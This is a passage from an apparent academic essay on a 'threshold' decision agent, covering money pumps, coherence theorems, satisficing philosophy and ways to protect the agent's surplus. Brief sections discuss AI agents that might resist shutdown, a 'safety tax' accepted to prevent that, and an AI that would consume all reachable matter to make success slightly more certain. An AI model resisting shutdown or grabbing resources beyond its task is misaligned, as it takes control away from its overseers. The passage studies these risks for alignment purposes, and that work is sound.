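The swap of 100/8 for 20/0 raises a different question, whether to judge the gamble as a whole or by its results. For gambles, Thornley counts a strategy as dominated only if the agent could have had a lottery it strictly prefers to the one it gets. By that definition 20/0 is acceptable, since the agent is indifferent between the two gambles. But Thornley also expects advanced agents to obey statewise dominance, and describes violating it as shooting oneself in the foot. The threshold agent violates it by accepting 20/0.

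| Trade | V before and after | Gustafsson's principle | Thornley's test, if only the agent's ranking counts | Thornley's test, if the agent cares about all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for 10 | 10 and 10 | not violated | not exploitation | exploitation |
| 100/8 for 20/0 | 10 and 10 | not violated | exploitation only if heads and tails count separately | exploitation |
| 10 for 10/0, by double or nothing | 10 and 5 | limit version violated if the trader repeats the bet | exploitation | exploitation |
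| 18/2 for 16/0, to buy protection | 10 and 8 | violated | exploitation | exploitation |

The verdicts in the last two rows assume that the agent knew what was coming. Thornley points out that a dominated result may reflect the agent's ignorance, and be no evidence against its preferences, if the agent does not know which trades it will face or cannot reason backwards from them. For example, a short-sighted agent that loses everything at double or nothing might have reasonable preferences.

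Missing a gain is different from being exploited. Gustafsson imagines a trader who offers someone more and more money in an endless series of trades. The person can stop at any point and keep what they have, but if they never stop, they must return it all and pay extra. Wherever they stop, they could have had more by stopping one offer later. Gustafsson does not treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because even someone with sensible preferences cannot avoid it here. A threshold agent that starts with 10, however, can turn down the first offer and, by its own ranking, miss nothing.

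### Schemes the agent was free to refuse

All four trades depend on how the agent settles a tie, or expects to settle one, so none of these schemes is forcing. Gustafsson thinks non-forcing pumps are poor ways to exploit an agent because the trader may have to give something up, as when the person with the apple takes the orange and keeps it.

That reason mostly does not apply to the threshold agent. A trader who asks for 90 of its 100 and gets a refusal is no worse off than before. The same is true of a trader who offers 20/0 for 100/8, or who offers to sell protection. Only in double or nothing can the trader lose money, because the agent might win 10 and keep it. But the bet is fair. If the agent returns its winnings with probability q, the trader's average profit per round is

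10 × 1/2 − 10 × (1 − q) × 1/2 = 5q,

which is never negative. The trader can therefore keep trying at no cost on average, even against an agent that rarely gives in.

Gustafsson also argues that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if nothing forced the person to complete it. If the person's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the choices must then have been irrational. Gustafsson's reason is that people choose at particular moments, so a rule against a whole sequence can guide them only by ruling out a choice at some moment. Gustafsson blames the first swap in the fruit case, because by the second the person can no longer have the apple for free and does not prefer the orange to the apple minus a penny.

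By this reasoning, the agent's mistake in double or nothing is taking the bet. When it holds 20 and gives back 10, it turns down nothing that it prefers to what it keeps, so the mistake must have come earlier, when it risked a sure 10. Gustafsson's rule for agents with complete preferences gives the same answer. Roughly, an agent should not choose an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better, given the choices it might rationally make later. Taking the bet leads to 20/0, with a V of 10, if the agent would keep its winnings, and to 10/0, with a V of 5, if it would return them. Refusing the bet guarantees 10, so a careful agent refuses.

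On Gustafsson's view, even an agent that is certain it will keep its winnings should refuse. Its tie rule does not make returning them later irrational, so a careful agent has to allow for that possibility. This seems too strict for a machine with a fixed tie rule, which would have no chance of returning the money.

The rule does not determine whether the agent should pay for protection. Refusing leads to a V of 10 or 6, depending on how the agent settles the later tie. Paying 2 leads to a V of 8, which is between the two. A lower fee would not make paying compulsory, because any fee leaves V below the 10 that the agent might have kept.

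An agent that is sure it would give up the 18 might say that 18/2 was never really available. Gustafsson considers a similar defence for people with cyclic preferences, who cannot trust themselves to carry out the plan of refusing every offer. Gustafsson replies that the plan is unworkable because of their own preferences, which the argument is meant to criticise. But the threshold agent's preferences allow it to keep the 18. Its plan is unworkable because of its tie rule, so Gustafsson's reply counts against the tie rule and not the ranking.

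This limits what the pump can prove. Gustafsson infers irrational preferences from a bad result using the further principle that preferences are irrational if they force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. The protection scheme does not force the threshold agent to violate one. The swap of 100/8 for 20/0 is a single choice, with no later choice to foresee, so anyone who thinks it irrational has to appeal to dominance directly.

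### The dispute over coherence theorems

These distinctions matter in a long-running argument among AI safety researchers about whether advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out the usual case that they will. On this argument, if an agent's preferences cannot be understood as maximising expected utility, someone can manipulate it into giving up things it values for no gain. Capable agents would presumably avoid this, so they would become maximisers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still gives "coherence theorems" as one reason to expect maximisers, though it calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

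Thornley argues that no theorem proves the claim this argument relies on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Neither this theorem nor Savage's is about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is about them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

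Dutch book arguments, which construct bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs and place no limits on preferences. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) works out how large such a loss can be when a model's current predictions differ from the predictions it expects to make after updating. If D is the distance between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest share of the model's starting wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking is

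D/(1 + D).

With D at 0.25, that is 20%. The threshold agent knows the coin is fair and updates correctly when it lands, so its D is 0 and a bettor could take nothing from it this way. It can still lose 90 because of how it ranks money.

Thornley accepts that there are money-pump arguments for the axioms, but these rely on assumptions that someone could reject. The threshold agent is a useful example because it violates only independence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that no utility function represents its preferences, but does not show that it must lose anything. Gustafsson's money pumps for independence need further premises, such as the Souring Principle, that this agent does not satisfy.

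Still, the agent is not an ideal example for Thornley's side. Its strict preference for 96/0 over 10/4 requires it to choose a statewise dominated option, whatever its tie rule. If it keeps the 96 when the coin lands heads, nobody has exploited it. The trader who sold it the extra 90 for 4 loses 41 on average. But someone who thinks non-maximisers act against their own interests could fairly point to this choice.

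Maximisers can also be indifferent between an option and one that dominates it. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post based on joint work with Jingni Yang, shows that Savage's axioms imply this in some cases. Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The axioms then imply that each state has a probability of zero, although together the states have a probability of 1. Now suppose an option is improved by 1/n units of utility in state n, for every n. The new option is better in every state. But the first thousand states have a total probability of zero, and the improvement in every other state is less than 1/1,000, so the expected improvement is also less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any larger number, so the expected improvement is zero and the agent is indifferent.

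The post says that this is not a money pump, and that exploiting it would require further assumptions about trade. The problem also disappears if the probabilities of infinitely many separate events have to add up in the usual way, which means giving up Savage's idea that every set of states has a probability. This failure is therefore much more remote than the threshold agent's, which requires only a single coin. But it shows that satisfying Savage's axioms does not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated options.

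### The rock

One critic of Thornley offered a quick argument for completeness. If an agent cannot compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent will not object. Thornley answered that an agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The critic replied that a rock also escapes domination, since it has no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated.

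Thornley responded that the rock is a poor comparison, because we can describe it as indifferent among all options, which makes its preferences complete. The agents Thornley has in mind prefer A to a slightly worse version of A, but do not rank either against B. Another commenter said that an agent with one such gap in its preferences would differ very little from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but added that agents can have any number of gaps and may then behave quite differently.

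How much the threshold agent resembles a rock depends on the threshold its designer chooses. If nobody can hold less than 0 and the threshold is 0, then V is 0 for every lottery and the agent is indifferent to everything. If the threshold is higher than any amount the agent could ever hold, it is an ordinary maximiser of expected money. Both extremes satisfy independence. With a threshold of 10, the agent doesn't care about the 90 it gives up when it swaps 100 for 10, so the critic could say that it avoids domination only by not wanting the money. But it does care about the 8 it loses on tails when it accepts 20/0.

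Thornley's policy also protects an agent less with ties than with gaps. An agent that turned down a sure 10 to play double or nothing, and won, would hold 20. The policy would let it give back 10, because the remaining 10 is no worse than what it turned down. To protect itself, the agent would have to compare complete plans as they looked before the toss, which is how Thornley extends the policy to uncertain trades.

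### Whether capable agents would be pressed to become maximisers

Even if non-maximisers are exploitable, advanced AI systems might not avoid exploitation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales for challenges to the view that artificial agents are goal-maximisers. Bales rejects all three premises of an argument he examines: that violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict it.

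Bales challenges the first premise by noting that nobody has found a true exploitation argument for continuity, only one that involves an almost certain loss. This objection does not help the threshold agent, which satisfies continuity.

Bales's case against the second premise is more relevant. Developers and competition will probably make AI systems less exploitable, but complete immunity has drawbacks and may bring little benefit. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive. Exploitable preferences do harm only if someone knows about them and is willing and able to take advantage. Fraud and threats work even on perfect maximisers. The effort of making an agent's preferences consistent could also go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of the stock market.

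How far this reassures us about the threshold agent depends on its tie rule. If it always accepts ties, a trader can discover the threshold and take all 90 in seven requests, so keeping the threshold secret offers little protection. Bales does expect some pressure towards maximising, particularly where exploitation is a serious risk, and an agent that trades with strangers every day would face that risk.

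Bales argues against the third premise by pointing out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. We could say, for example, that the threshold agent gets the most utility from having 10 after a trader has asked for the rest. To predict that the agent will protect its surplus, we would need to know that it wants more money, not just that it maximises expected utility.

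Recent tests of language models give some evidence about whether systems become coherent in practice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the inconsistencies in models' choices are just noise around a single hidden ranking. If they were, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models' choices broke this pattern significantly on every dataset. The threshold agent would fit the pattern, even if it tossed a coin between tied options. One of the models tested was gpt-oss-20b, which is fairly small, so its failures are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

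*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that language models choosing among investment portfolios responded to the economic content like textbook rational agents. But they often weighted identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed. Identical portfolios are tied, so a trader who controlled the labels could influence how these models broke the tie.

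We can also ask whether the threshold agent would want to change itself. Suppose it holds 18/2 and knows that it would give up the 18 if asked. The best it can expect is 16/0, by paying for protection. It would strictly prefer to change its tie rule if it could do so for free, because it would then keep 18/2. Becoming a maximiser would protect the 18 equally well, so the agent would be indifferent between the two changes. If it instead holds a sure 100 and expects a trader to ask for 90, it has no reason to change, because V is 10 either way.

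Any pressure to protect that 90 would have to come from someone who wants the agent to have it, such as its designer. Thorstad describes a similar conflict over agents trained to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In one game, the agent can press a button that extends play from two moves to five, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one with no preference about length presses it only half the time, and would do so even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax". Nobody has exploited the agent, and by its own preferences it has made no mistake. Its designers accepted the loss because they did not want it to resist being shut down.

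## Is it a mistake to give up a surplus for nothing?

Gustafsson and Thornley test whether an agent's choices serve its preferences, not whether the preferences are sensible. Many people would say that anyone who lets a stranger take 90 of their 100 for nothing is making a mistake, however consistent they are. Philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1980s, often with examples about selling a house.

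### Slote's moderate seller

In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) describes someone who is moving and wants a satisfactory price for their house, not the best price they could get. The seller isn't worried about failing to sell, doesn't mind the effort of bargaining, and isn't so rich that more money would be meaningless. They agree that a higher price would be better for them, but say they are satisfied with one that is good enough.

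Economists had already accepted that a rational seller might stop looking for higher offers. Slote wants to show that a rational person can also turn down something better that is available. One example is an office worker in mid-afternoon with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The worker isn't dieting or saving their appetite, and knows they would enjoy a snack, but feels fine without one and doesn't take it. Another is a fairy-tale hero who gets one wish and asks for enough money to be comfortable for life. When the wish-granter offers more, the hero declines.

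Slote also changes the house sale so that waiting carries no risk. An estate agent has received a firm bid that the seller considers good enough, and has told the bidder that it may take three or four days to reach the seller. The estate agent suggests using those days to see whether a better offer comes in, but the seller accepts the bid immediately.

Slote argues that a moderate person can believe that more money would benefit them and still not want it, because what a person wants can differ from what is good for them. Someone who dies to save others, for example, does what they most want to do, but it isn't best for them. Slote accepts that a particular moderate person might have another motive for turning down money, such as a fear that wealth would corrupt them, but sees no reason to assume that every moderate person has one.

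This distinction separates two agents that both rank lotteries by min(E, 10). The first judges that 100 would be better for it than 10 but doesn't want the extra 90. The second judges both amounts equally valuable. They respond identically to every offer, so a trader could not tell them apart, but most objections to Slote apply only to the first.

### Pettit's reply and the firm offer

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied that someone who takes the lesser option may have a reason to choose it, since it is good enough, but has no reason to choose it over the better one. Slote answers first that people don't always need a reason to choose one option over another. He recalls reading that Arthur Balfour, the British politician, once spent twenty minutes trying to decide which of two staircases to take to a party, when he could have taken either without being irrational. Slote's second answer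 is that "this is much more than I need" is itself a reason for a moderate person to take less, although it wouldn't persuade a maximiser.

The first answer fits the seller less well than it fits a threshold agent that sees no difference between 100 and 10. That agent can take either amount, just as Balfour could take either staircase, because the two are equally good. The seller, however, admits that a higher price would be better.

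Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, develops Pettit's point with the example of a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to take the smaller one. Schmidtz proposes that a choice is rational only if the person did not recognise clearly better reasons for choosing something else. A seller who takes the $200,000 doesn't meet this condition. A threshold agent that sees no difference between 100 and 10 does meet it, because it recognises no better reason for keeping the 100.

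However, passing the condition is not enough to make the swap rational, because Schmidtz thinks a rational choice must also have a reason. A commuter who is late for a train has a good reason to grab a blouse without looking, but no reason to wear that one instead of the one beside it. The threshold agent could have a similar reason to give up its 90 if it disliked haggling, but an agent that cares only about money has none.

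Byron describes a way to defend Slote by treating rationality like moral duty. Morality may require us to call an ambulance for a stranger but not to risk our lives for them, which would go beyond duty. Similarly, rationality might require us only to get enough, and anything more would be optional. This would permit the threshold agent to swap 100 for 10, though it wouldn't give the agent a reason to.

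Slote's own defence is narrower than it appears. In a footnote, he considers a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000, and denies that the seller should turn down the larger. Holding out for more money can be a form of "grubbing", but accepting a higher offer that has already been made is not. The seller might also need the extra $10,000 one day, whereas the hero's wish guarantees that the hero will never need more. The seller is therefore a poor precedent for an agent that hands back money it already holds. The hero is a better precedent, but only if the agent will never need the money.

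The threshold agent accounts for later needs if it foresees them. Suppose its threshold is 10, it holds 100, and it has a 50% chance of receiving a bill for 50 next month. The bill's expected cost is 25, so the agent's expected holding is 75 and its surplus is 65 instead of 90. A trader could still take all 65, leaving the agent with 35 before the bill and 15 in debt if the bill arrived. Someone who wanted to be sure of having 10 left would keep 60.

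### Settling for less with and without a reason

*We Are Optimizers* describes a seller, Moe, who has five firm offers, each 20% higher than the one before. Moe knows about all five from the start, loses nothing by waiting, and has only the price to consider, so there is no practical reason to take less. The paper argues that Moe can't rationally take the fourth offer. A reason for taking it, such as friendship with the fourth buyer, would justify the choice only if it made up for the lower price. But then the fourth offer would be at least as good as the fifth overall, and Moe would still be optimising.

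The same paper reinterprets Patricia Greenspan's example of a traveller who stays on the Italian Riviera although they would be happier in Rome. Suppose a day on the Riviera is worth 10 and a day in Rome is worth 12. The traveller has seven days left, the journey takes one of them, and the inconvenience costs 2. Going to Rome is then worth

6 × 12 − 2 = 70,

which is exactly what seven days on the Riviera are worth. Staying might look like satisficing, but it is as good as going.

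Schmidtz allows that people can have reasons for moderation. Someone might like living modestly, or might limit their desire for wealth to have more time for their children and their health. Tucker calls choosing an option when a better one is available "submaximizing", and argues that when a person has a motive for it, we shouldn't call it satisficing.

None of these reasons can explain why a threshold agent gives up 90 for nothing. If it liked living modestly, it would prefer 10 to 100 and would not be indifferent. If it gave up the money to save time, it would be getting something in return. Slote's argument that moderation can be a reason for taking less therefore doesn't help an indifferent agent. Its best defence is Balfour's argument that a person may take either of two options that seem equally good.

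That defence also permits waste. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, makes this objection to Slote's moral theory, on which an action is right if its consequences are good enough. Bradley formulates several versions of the theory and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. The threshold agent's ranking also permits this. Suppose the agent has its 100 in banknotes and could burn 90 of them. V is 10 either way, so the ranking permits the agent to burn them.

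Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, says that permitting such gratuitously bad choices has made the theory unpopular, and considers a repair by Richard Yetter Chappell, who limits how much willpower morality can demand but requires people to do at least as much good as they could with the effort they make. This would rule out burning money that someone could use, since leaving it alone takes no more effort. Slater still finds the repaired theory unsatisfactory. Chappell's repair also concerns what we owe to others, and gives the agent no reason to value the 90 for itself.

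Whether indifference above a threshold is reasonable also depends on what the agent is counting. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) argues that a formal principle can make sense for one kind of value and not another. We can understand Nietzsche's idea that society should maximise the excellence of its most excellent members, even if we reject it, but nobody thinks society should maximise the happiness of its happiest members. The paper also describes settling for a fixed level of subjective goods as very attractive, citing Slote's example of the person who has had a good lunch. It would be much harder to defend a hospital that was indifferent between saving 10 patients and saving 100. Money is somewhere in between, because its value depends on what someone will do with it.

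### Do people who settle for less end up worse off?

Psychologists have studied whether people who want the best do better than people who settle for enough. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed students from 11 colleges and universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. In November 2001, 548 students rated their agreement from 1 to 9 with eleven statements, including one about checking other radio stations even when fairly satisfied with the current one. The researchers treated high scorers as maximisers and low scorers as satisficers. They surveyed the students again in February 2002, when 69.5% responded, and in May, when 56% did.

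| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job, from 1 to 9 | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November, from 1 to 9 | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May, from 1 to 9 | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Wishing they had pursued more options, from 1 to 9 | 5.09 | 4.52 |

Maximisers' starting salaries were $7,430 (20%) higher. With controls for factors such as gender, subject, grades and university rank, each extra point on the maximising scale was associated with about $2,630 more in salary. Maximisers didn't receive significantly more interviews or offers, but they relied more on rankings, advice and comparisons with other students, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in salary.

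Maximisers were less satisfied with their jobs even after the researchers controlled for salary. They were more likely to fantasise about jobs they weren't pursuing and to wish they had pursued more, and these two tendencies accounted statistically for their lower satisfaction. They were also unhappier about the search from the start, but the pattern was similar after the researchers controlled for this.

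The study was observational, so it can't show that maximising caused the higher salaries or the lower satisfaction. The salary analysis included only students who had accepted jobs, probably about 125 judging by the reported degrees of freedom. Iyengar and colleagues point out that salary is only one measure of success, and that they asked students how satisfied they expected to be, not how satisfied they were after starting work.

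The scale may also be part of the problem, and critics have questioned whether it adequately measures maximising. One of its statements is about having difficulty finding clothes one really loves, but someone could agree just because they are hard to please. *Are maximizers really unhappy?* questions whether the reported link with unhappiness reflects maximising or the way researchers measured it. However, Kokkoris (2019), in *Maximizing Without Borders*, found in two studies that people with high general scores also tended to maximise in particular kinds of decision, from consumer goods to major life choices. That gives some support for using a general scale to study job searches.

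Later research supports the finding on satisfaction better than the finding on pay. According to *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance*, many studies using the original scale have linked maximising to lower life satisfaction. But when it tested three different scales on workers, maximising did not predict outcomes at work particularly strongly. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) found more regret among maximisers, using shopping records from Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace. The effects on job searches remain unclear, so *Maximizing and Satisficing in Job Search* (2026) developed a new scale for them, using a sample of 1,052 people.

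The satisficing students had never held the extra $7,430. They had probably never received the better-paid offer, and many would have taken it if they had, so the study doesn't show how people feel about giving up money they already hold. Its finding that someone can earn less and be more satisfied supports Schmidtz's view that limiting one's desires can serve other goals. But it gives an agent less reason to give up a surplus if the agent gains neither time nor satisfaction from having less.

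### Who gains from the surplus

Giving the 90 to a trader would help the trader, while burning it would help nobody. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off by their own preferences and nobody worse off by theirs. If only the agent and the trader are affected, moving the 90 to the trader is a Pareto improvement. But moving it to anyone else who wants money would be one too, so this doesn't show that the trader should be the one to get it.

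When chance is involved, the answer can depend on whether we ask before or after the coin toss. The harmless swap of 100/8 for 12/8 and the harmful swap of 100/8 for 20/0 are both Pareto improvements before the toss. After the toss, the harmless swap still hurts nobody, but the harmful one is not a Pareto improvement if the coin lands tails.

The first welfare theorem doesn't guarantee that a market will move the threshold agent's surplus to people who want it. The theorem says that no Pareto improvement is possible in a competitive equilibrium, where everyone has chosen the best bundle of goods they can afford and supply equals demand. But it requires local nonsatiation, which means that for any bundle a person might have, there is a bundle arbitrarily close to it that they strictly prefer. The threshold agent satisfies this condition when it has less than 10 and violates it when it has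 10 or more.

To see why the theorem needs this condition, suppose the market is in equilibrium and someone proposes a redistribution that helps some people and harms nobody.

1. Anyone who would be better off must be getting a bundle they couldn't afford, since otherwise they would have bought it already.
2. Anyone who would be just as well off must be getting a bundle that costs at least as much as they had to spend. If it cost less, local nonsatiation implies that they could have afforded a slightly different bundle that they preferred.
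3. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than everything people own. But the redistribution only moves existing goods around, so this is impossible.

The threshold agent breaks step 2, because 10 suits it as well as 100 and costs 90 less.

For example, suppose the agent has 100 loaves of bread, a trader has none, and each loaf costs 1. The agent's threshold is still 10, now counted in loaves. It can't do better than keeping all 100, and the trader can't afford any. This is a competitive equilibrium, but giving the trader 90 loaves would be a Pareto improvement.

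If the agent takes only the 10 loaves it needs, there may be no equilibrium. At any price above zero, the other 90 loaves go unsold because the trader has nothing to pay with. At a price of zero, the trader wants an unlimited amount. In *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences* (1992), the economist Andreu Mas-Colell let people spend more than their own goods are worth, which uses the income that satiated people leave unspent. If everyone can spend enough extra to buy 90 loaves, the trader buys 90, the agent takes 10, and supply equals demand.

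### Whether a harmless transfer can be unfair

A transfer may be unfair even if it harms nobody. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that people can exploit others who consent to a deal and benefit from it. For Wertheimer, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and a fair price is roughly what a competitive market would produce. By this standard, a tow-truck owner who charges a driver stranded in a snowstorm ten times the usual price exploits the driver, even if the driver pays gladly and is much better off for it.

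By the same standard, a trader who charges the agent 90 for a trinket that shops sell for 1 takes unfair advantage of the agent, although the trade does not violate Gustafsson's principle.

The standard is less helpful when the trader asks for 90 and offers nothing. As a sale, this would be as unfair as possible, because the market price of 90 in money is 90. But people also give money away, and a gift has no fair price. If the agent understands the request and nobody has deceived or pressured it, the transfer looks like a gift. It looks less like one if the trader arranges for the money to disappear on Friday unless the agent objects, or adds ninety-nine contracts to a list because the agent picks at random. In those cases the trader is exploiting how the agent settles ties rather than relying on any wish to give.

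Slote's distinction between wanting something and benefiting from it also bears on whether taking a surplus is fair. Suppose an employee is content with $30,000 a year and never asks for more, although similar jobs pay $45,000. The employee may agree that the extra $15,000 would be good for them. An employer who keeps it is profiting from the employee's modesty, and the employee's contentment doesn't make the pay fair. The economist Amartya Sen argues that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want very little, so their satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well they are doing. But if the agent is a program that would not benefit from the extra money, it is hard to see how taking it could be unfair to the program.

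### When the agent acts for someone else

The answer changes if the money belongs to someone who wants it. Suppose a seller wants as much as possible for their house, but tells their estate agent only that $80,000 would be enough. If the estate agent treats $80,000 as a threshold, they will be indifferent between firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000. Accepting the smaller offer saves the buyer $10,000 at the seller's expense, so it is not a Pareto improvement on accepting the larger one.

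A threshold agent can cause the same kind of loss when it manages money for an owner who has no threshold and cares about the average amount.

| What the agent does | V before and after | Effect on the owner's average |
|---|---|---|
| swaps 100 for 10 | 10 and 10 | loses 90 |
| swaps 100/8 for 12/8 | 10 and 10 | loses 44 |
| keeps 100 when offered 200 for it | 10 and 10 | misses a gain of 100 |
| swaps 10/4 for 96/0 and keeps any winnings | 7 and 10 | gains 41 |

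Swapping 100/8 for 12/8 was harmless by the agent's own ranking, but the owner loses 88 if the coin lands heads. Keeping its current holding in a tie protected the agent's surplus in ordinary trades, but now it means turning down 200. Swapping 10/4 for 96/0 gives the owner more on average, although it looked like a mistake by the agent's ranking of sure amounts.

When an agent manages someone else's money, giving up the surplus isn't a gift, because the money isn't the agent's to give away. Estate agents and trustees generally have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, even if they are personally indifferent to the outcome. A trader who knows the money belongs to someone else, and asks for the surplus because the agent won't object, is taking advantage of the owner.

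The owner loses nothing if they share the agent's threshold. For example, they might need 10 to pay a bill and have no use for the rest. Or an owner might want the rest but accept the risk of losing it for another reason, as Thorstad's designers accept worse performance to get an agent that won't resist being shut down. If the owner wants all 100 and has no such reason, handing over 90 is a mistake by the owner's standards, caused by the decision to give the agent a threshold of 10.

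## Changing the agent so that its surplus is safe

An owner who wants to keep all 100 could change how the agent settles ties or what it values. Either change can stop the schemes described so far, but some changes also remove the benefit the threshold was meant to provide.

### Breaking ties by expected value

The obvious repair is to make the agent choose the higher expected value when two options tie. It would then refuse to trade its 100 for 10, or its 100/8 for 20/0. It might still stake a sure 10 on double or nothing, because both options average 10, but it would keep the 20 if it won, so it would lose nothing on average.

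However, this repair removes the threshold. Suppose X has a higher expected value than Y. If Y's expected value is below 10, then V(X) is greater than V(Y), so the agent prefers X. If Y's expected value is 10 or more, both have a V of 10, and the tie-breaker selects X. Ranking by min(E, 10) and then by E is therefore the same as ranking by E, so the agent is an ordinary maximiser.

Tie-breakers don't always have this effect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes a two-level ranking for AI systems that people need to be able to switch off. The system ranks options first by how well they obey a shutdown instruction, and uses performance on other tasks only to break ties. The second level doesn't undo the first because the two concern different things, whereas both levels in the repaired threshold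 agent concern average money.

Losing the threshold matters if the owner had a reason for it. The online article *Mild optimization* gives the example of asking an AI to paint one car pink. We want it to paint the car and stop, not fill galaxies with pink cars. An owner who chose a threshold to get an agent that stops would not want this repair.

### Keeping the current holding

Making the agent keep what it has when it is indifferent to a swap leaves its preferences unchanged. It then accepts only trades it strictly prefers, which always raise its average, so a trader who deals only in money can't profit from it on average, either by selling it extra money on heads or by selling it protection.

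Sami Petersen has proposed a similar solution for agents with preferential gaps, which is a rule for making a series of choices. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the rule protects these agents from money pumps even though their preferences remain incomplete.

The keeping rule also stops the agent from wasting its surplus on its own, with no trader involved. The Arbital article *Other-izing* considers a satisficer that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If it had a policy worth 0.98, it could mix in a small chance of a worthless one and still be satisfied. By the same reasoning, a threshold agent with 100 could accept a 90% chance of losing everything, because a 10% chance of keeping 100 averages 10, which meets its threshold.

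The article also describes a "meliorizer", which replaces its current policy only with one of higher expected utility. If its utility were money, a meliorizer would swap 100 for 200, while the threshold agent with the keeping rule would keep the 100, so the owner's surplus is safe but can't grow through trade.

The rule doesn't help when the agent has nothing to keep. Suppose it holds 0 and an employer offers to pay it either 10 or 100. The agent prefers both to 0 but is indifferent between them, so it needs another way to choose. If the employer pays it 10 first and then offers to replace that with 100, the rule makes it keep the 10.

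An adversary can exploit this by controlling what counts as the current holding. Suppose the agent's 100 comes from a contract that is about to end, and the trader writes the renewal form. The form offers 10 or 100, with 10 preselected. The agent holds neither renewal yet, and if it treats the preselected option as its current holding, it loses 90.

Trinkets also cause difficulty. If the agent keeps its holding only when options tie on both money and trinkets, it will still give up 90 for one trinket. If it keeps its holding whenever options tie on money, it will refuse that deal, but it will also refuse to spend 1 of its 100 on a trinket in a shop.

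### Capping each outcome

The capped-outcome agent maximises E(min(v, 10)), so it counts 100 on heads as 10 and scores 100/8 as (10 + 8)/2 = 9. This table compares its scores for the offers that caused trouble.

| Offer | Score if it refuses | Score if it accepts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 for 100/8 | 9 | 5 | refuses |
| 20/0 for a sure 10 | 10 | 5 | refuses |
| 16/0 for 18/2, to buy protection | 6 | 5 | refuses |
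| 96/0 for 10/4 | 7 | 5 | refuses |
| 10 for a sure 100 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 10/8 for 100/8 | 9 | 9 | tie |

The agent refuses to buy protection even if it expects to swap the 18 for 10 after heads, because 10/2 also scores 6. But depending on how it breaks ties, it can still trade away 90 of a sure 100. It can also give up 100/8 in exchange for 10/8, which the original agent refuses to do. The trader gains 45 on average from that swap, compared with 44 from a single swap with the original agent before the toss.

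The capped-outcome agent satisfies independence because the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. If X scores higher than Y, mixing each with the same chance of Z leaves X ahead, and if X and Y tie, the mixtures tie too. The pumps relied on a difference between the agent's attitudes before and after a toss, and this removes that difference. The capped-outcome agent places no value on an extra 90 on heads either before or after the toss, so it won't pay for the extra 90.

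The earlier proof about strict trades now also covers ties if we track the agent's score instead of its average money, because a tied trade doesn't change the score. So if the agent knows the chances as well as the trader does, no series of accepted trades can leave it with a lottery it originally ranked below what it started with.

But independence doesn't require an agent to prefer 100 to 10, since an agent indifferent to everything would satisfy it. The capped-outcome agent therefore has consistent preferences and a surplus it doesn't mind losing.

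Unlike the threshold agent, it can also be made to give up money by a trader who offers certainty. The lottery 100/8 scores 9, so the agent must accept a sure 9.10 for it. The trader gains 44.90 on average, and no tie rule can prevent this. The threshold agent would refuse the trade, because 9.10 is below its threshold and the lottery's average of 54 is above it.

The same thing happens when the risk is tiny. Suppose the agent has a 99.9% chance of 100 and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The average is 99.90 but the score is only 9.99, so the agent must accept a sure 10 instead. It gives up 89.90 on average to remove a 0.1% risk. The agent prefers this trade under its own ranking, but an owner who wanted the money would not.

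*Mild optimization* describes a related problem with an AI system that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system gains nothing from a second pink car, but it still prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance. It would use all the matter it could reach if that made success slightly more likely. Capping the value of outcomes therefore stops an agent from wanting more than enough, but the agent will still use any amount of surplus to become more certain of having enough.

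### A value function that never stops rising

The owner could instead replace the cap with a curve that flattens but always rises. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value wealth w at approximately

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

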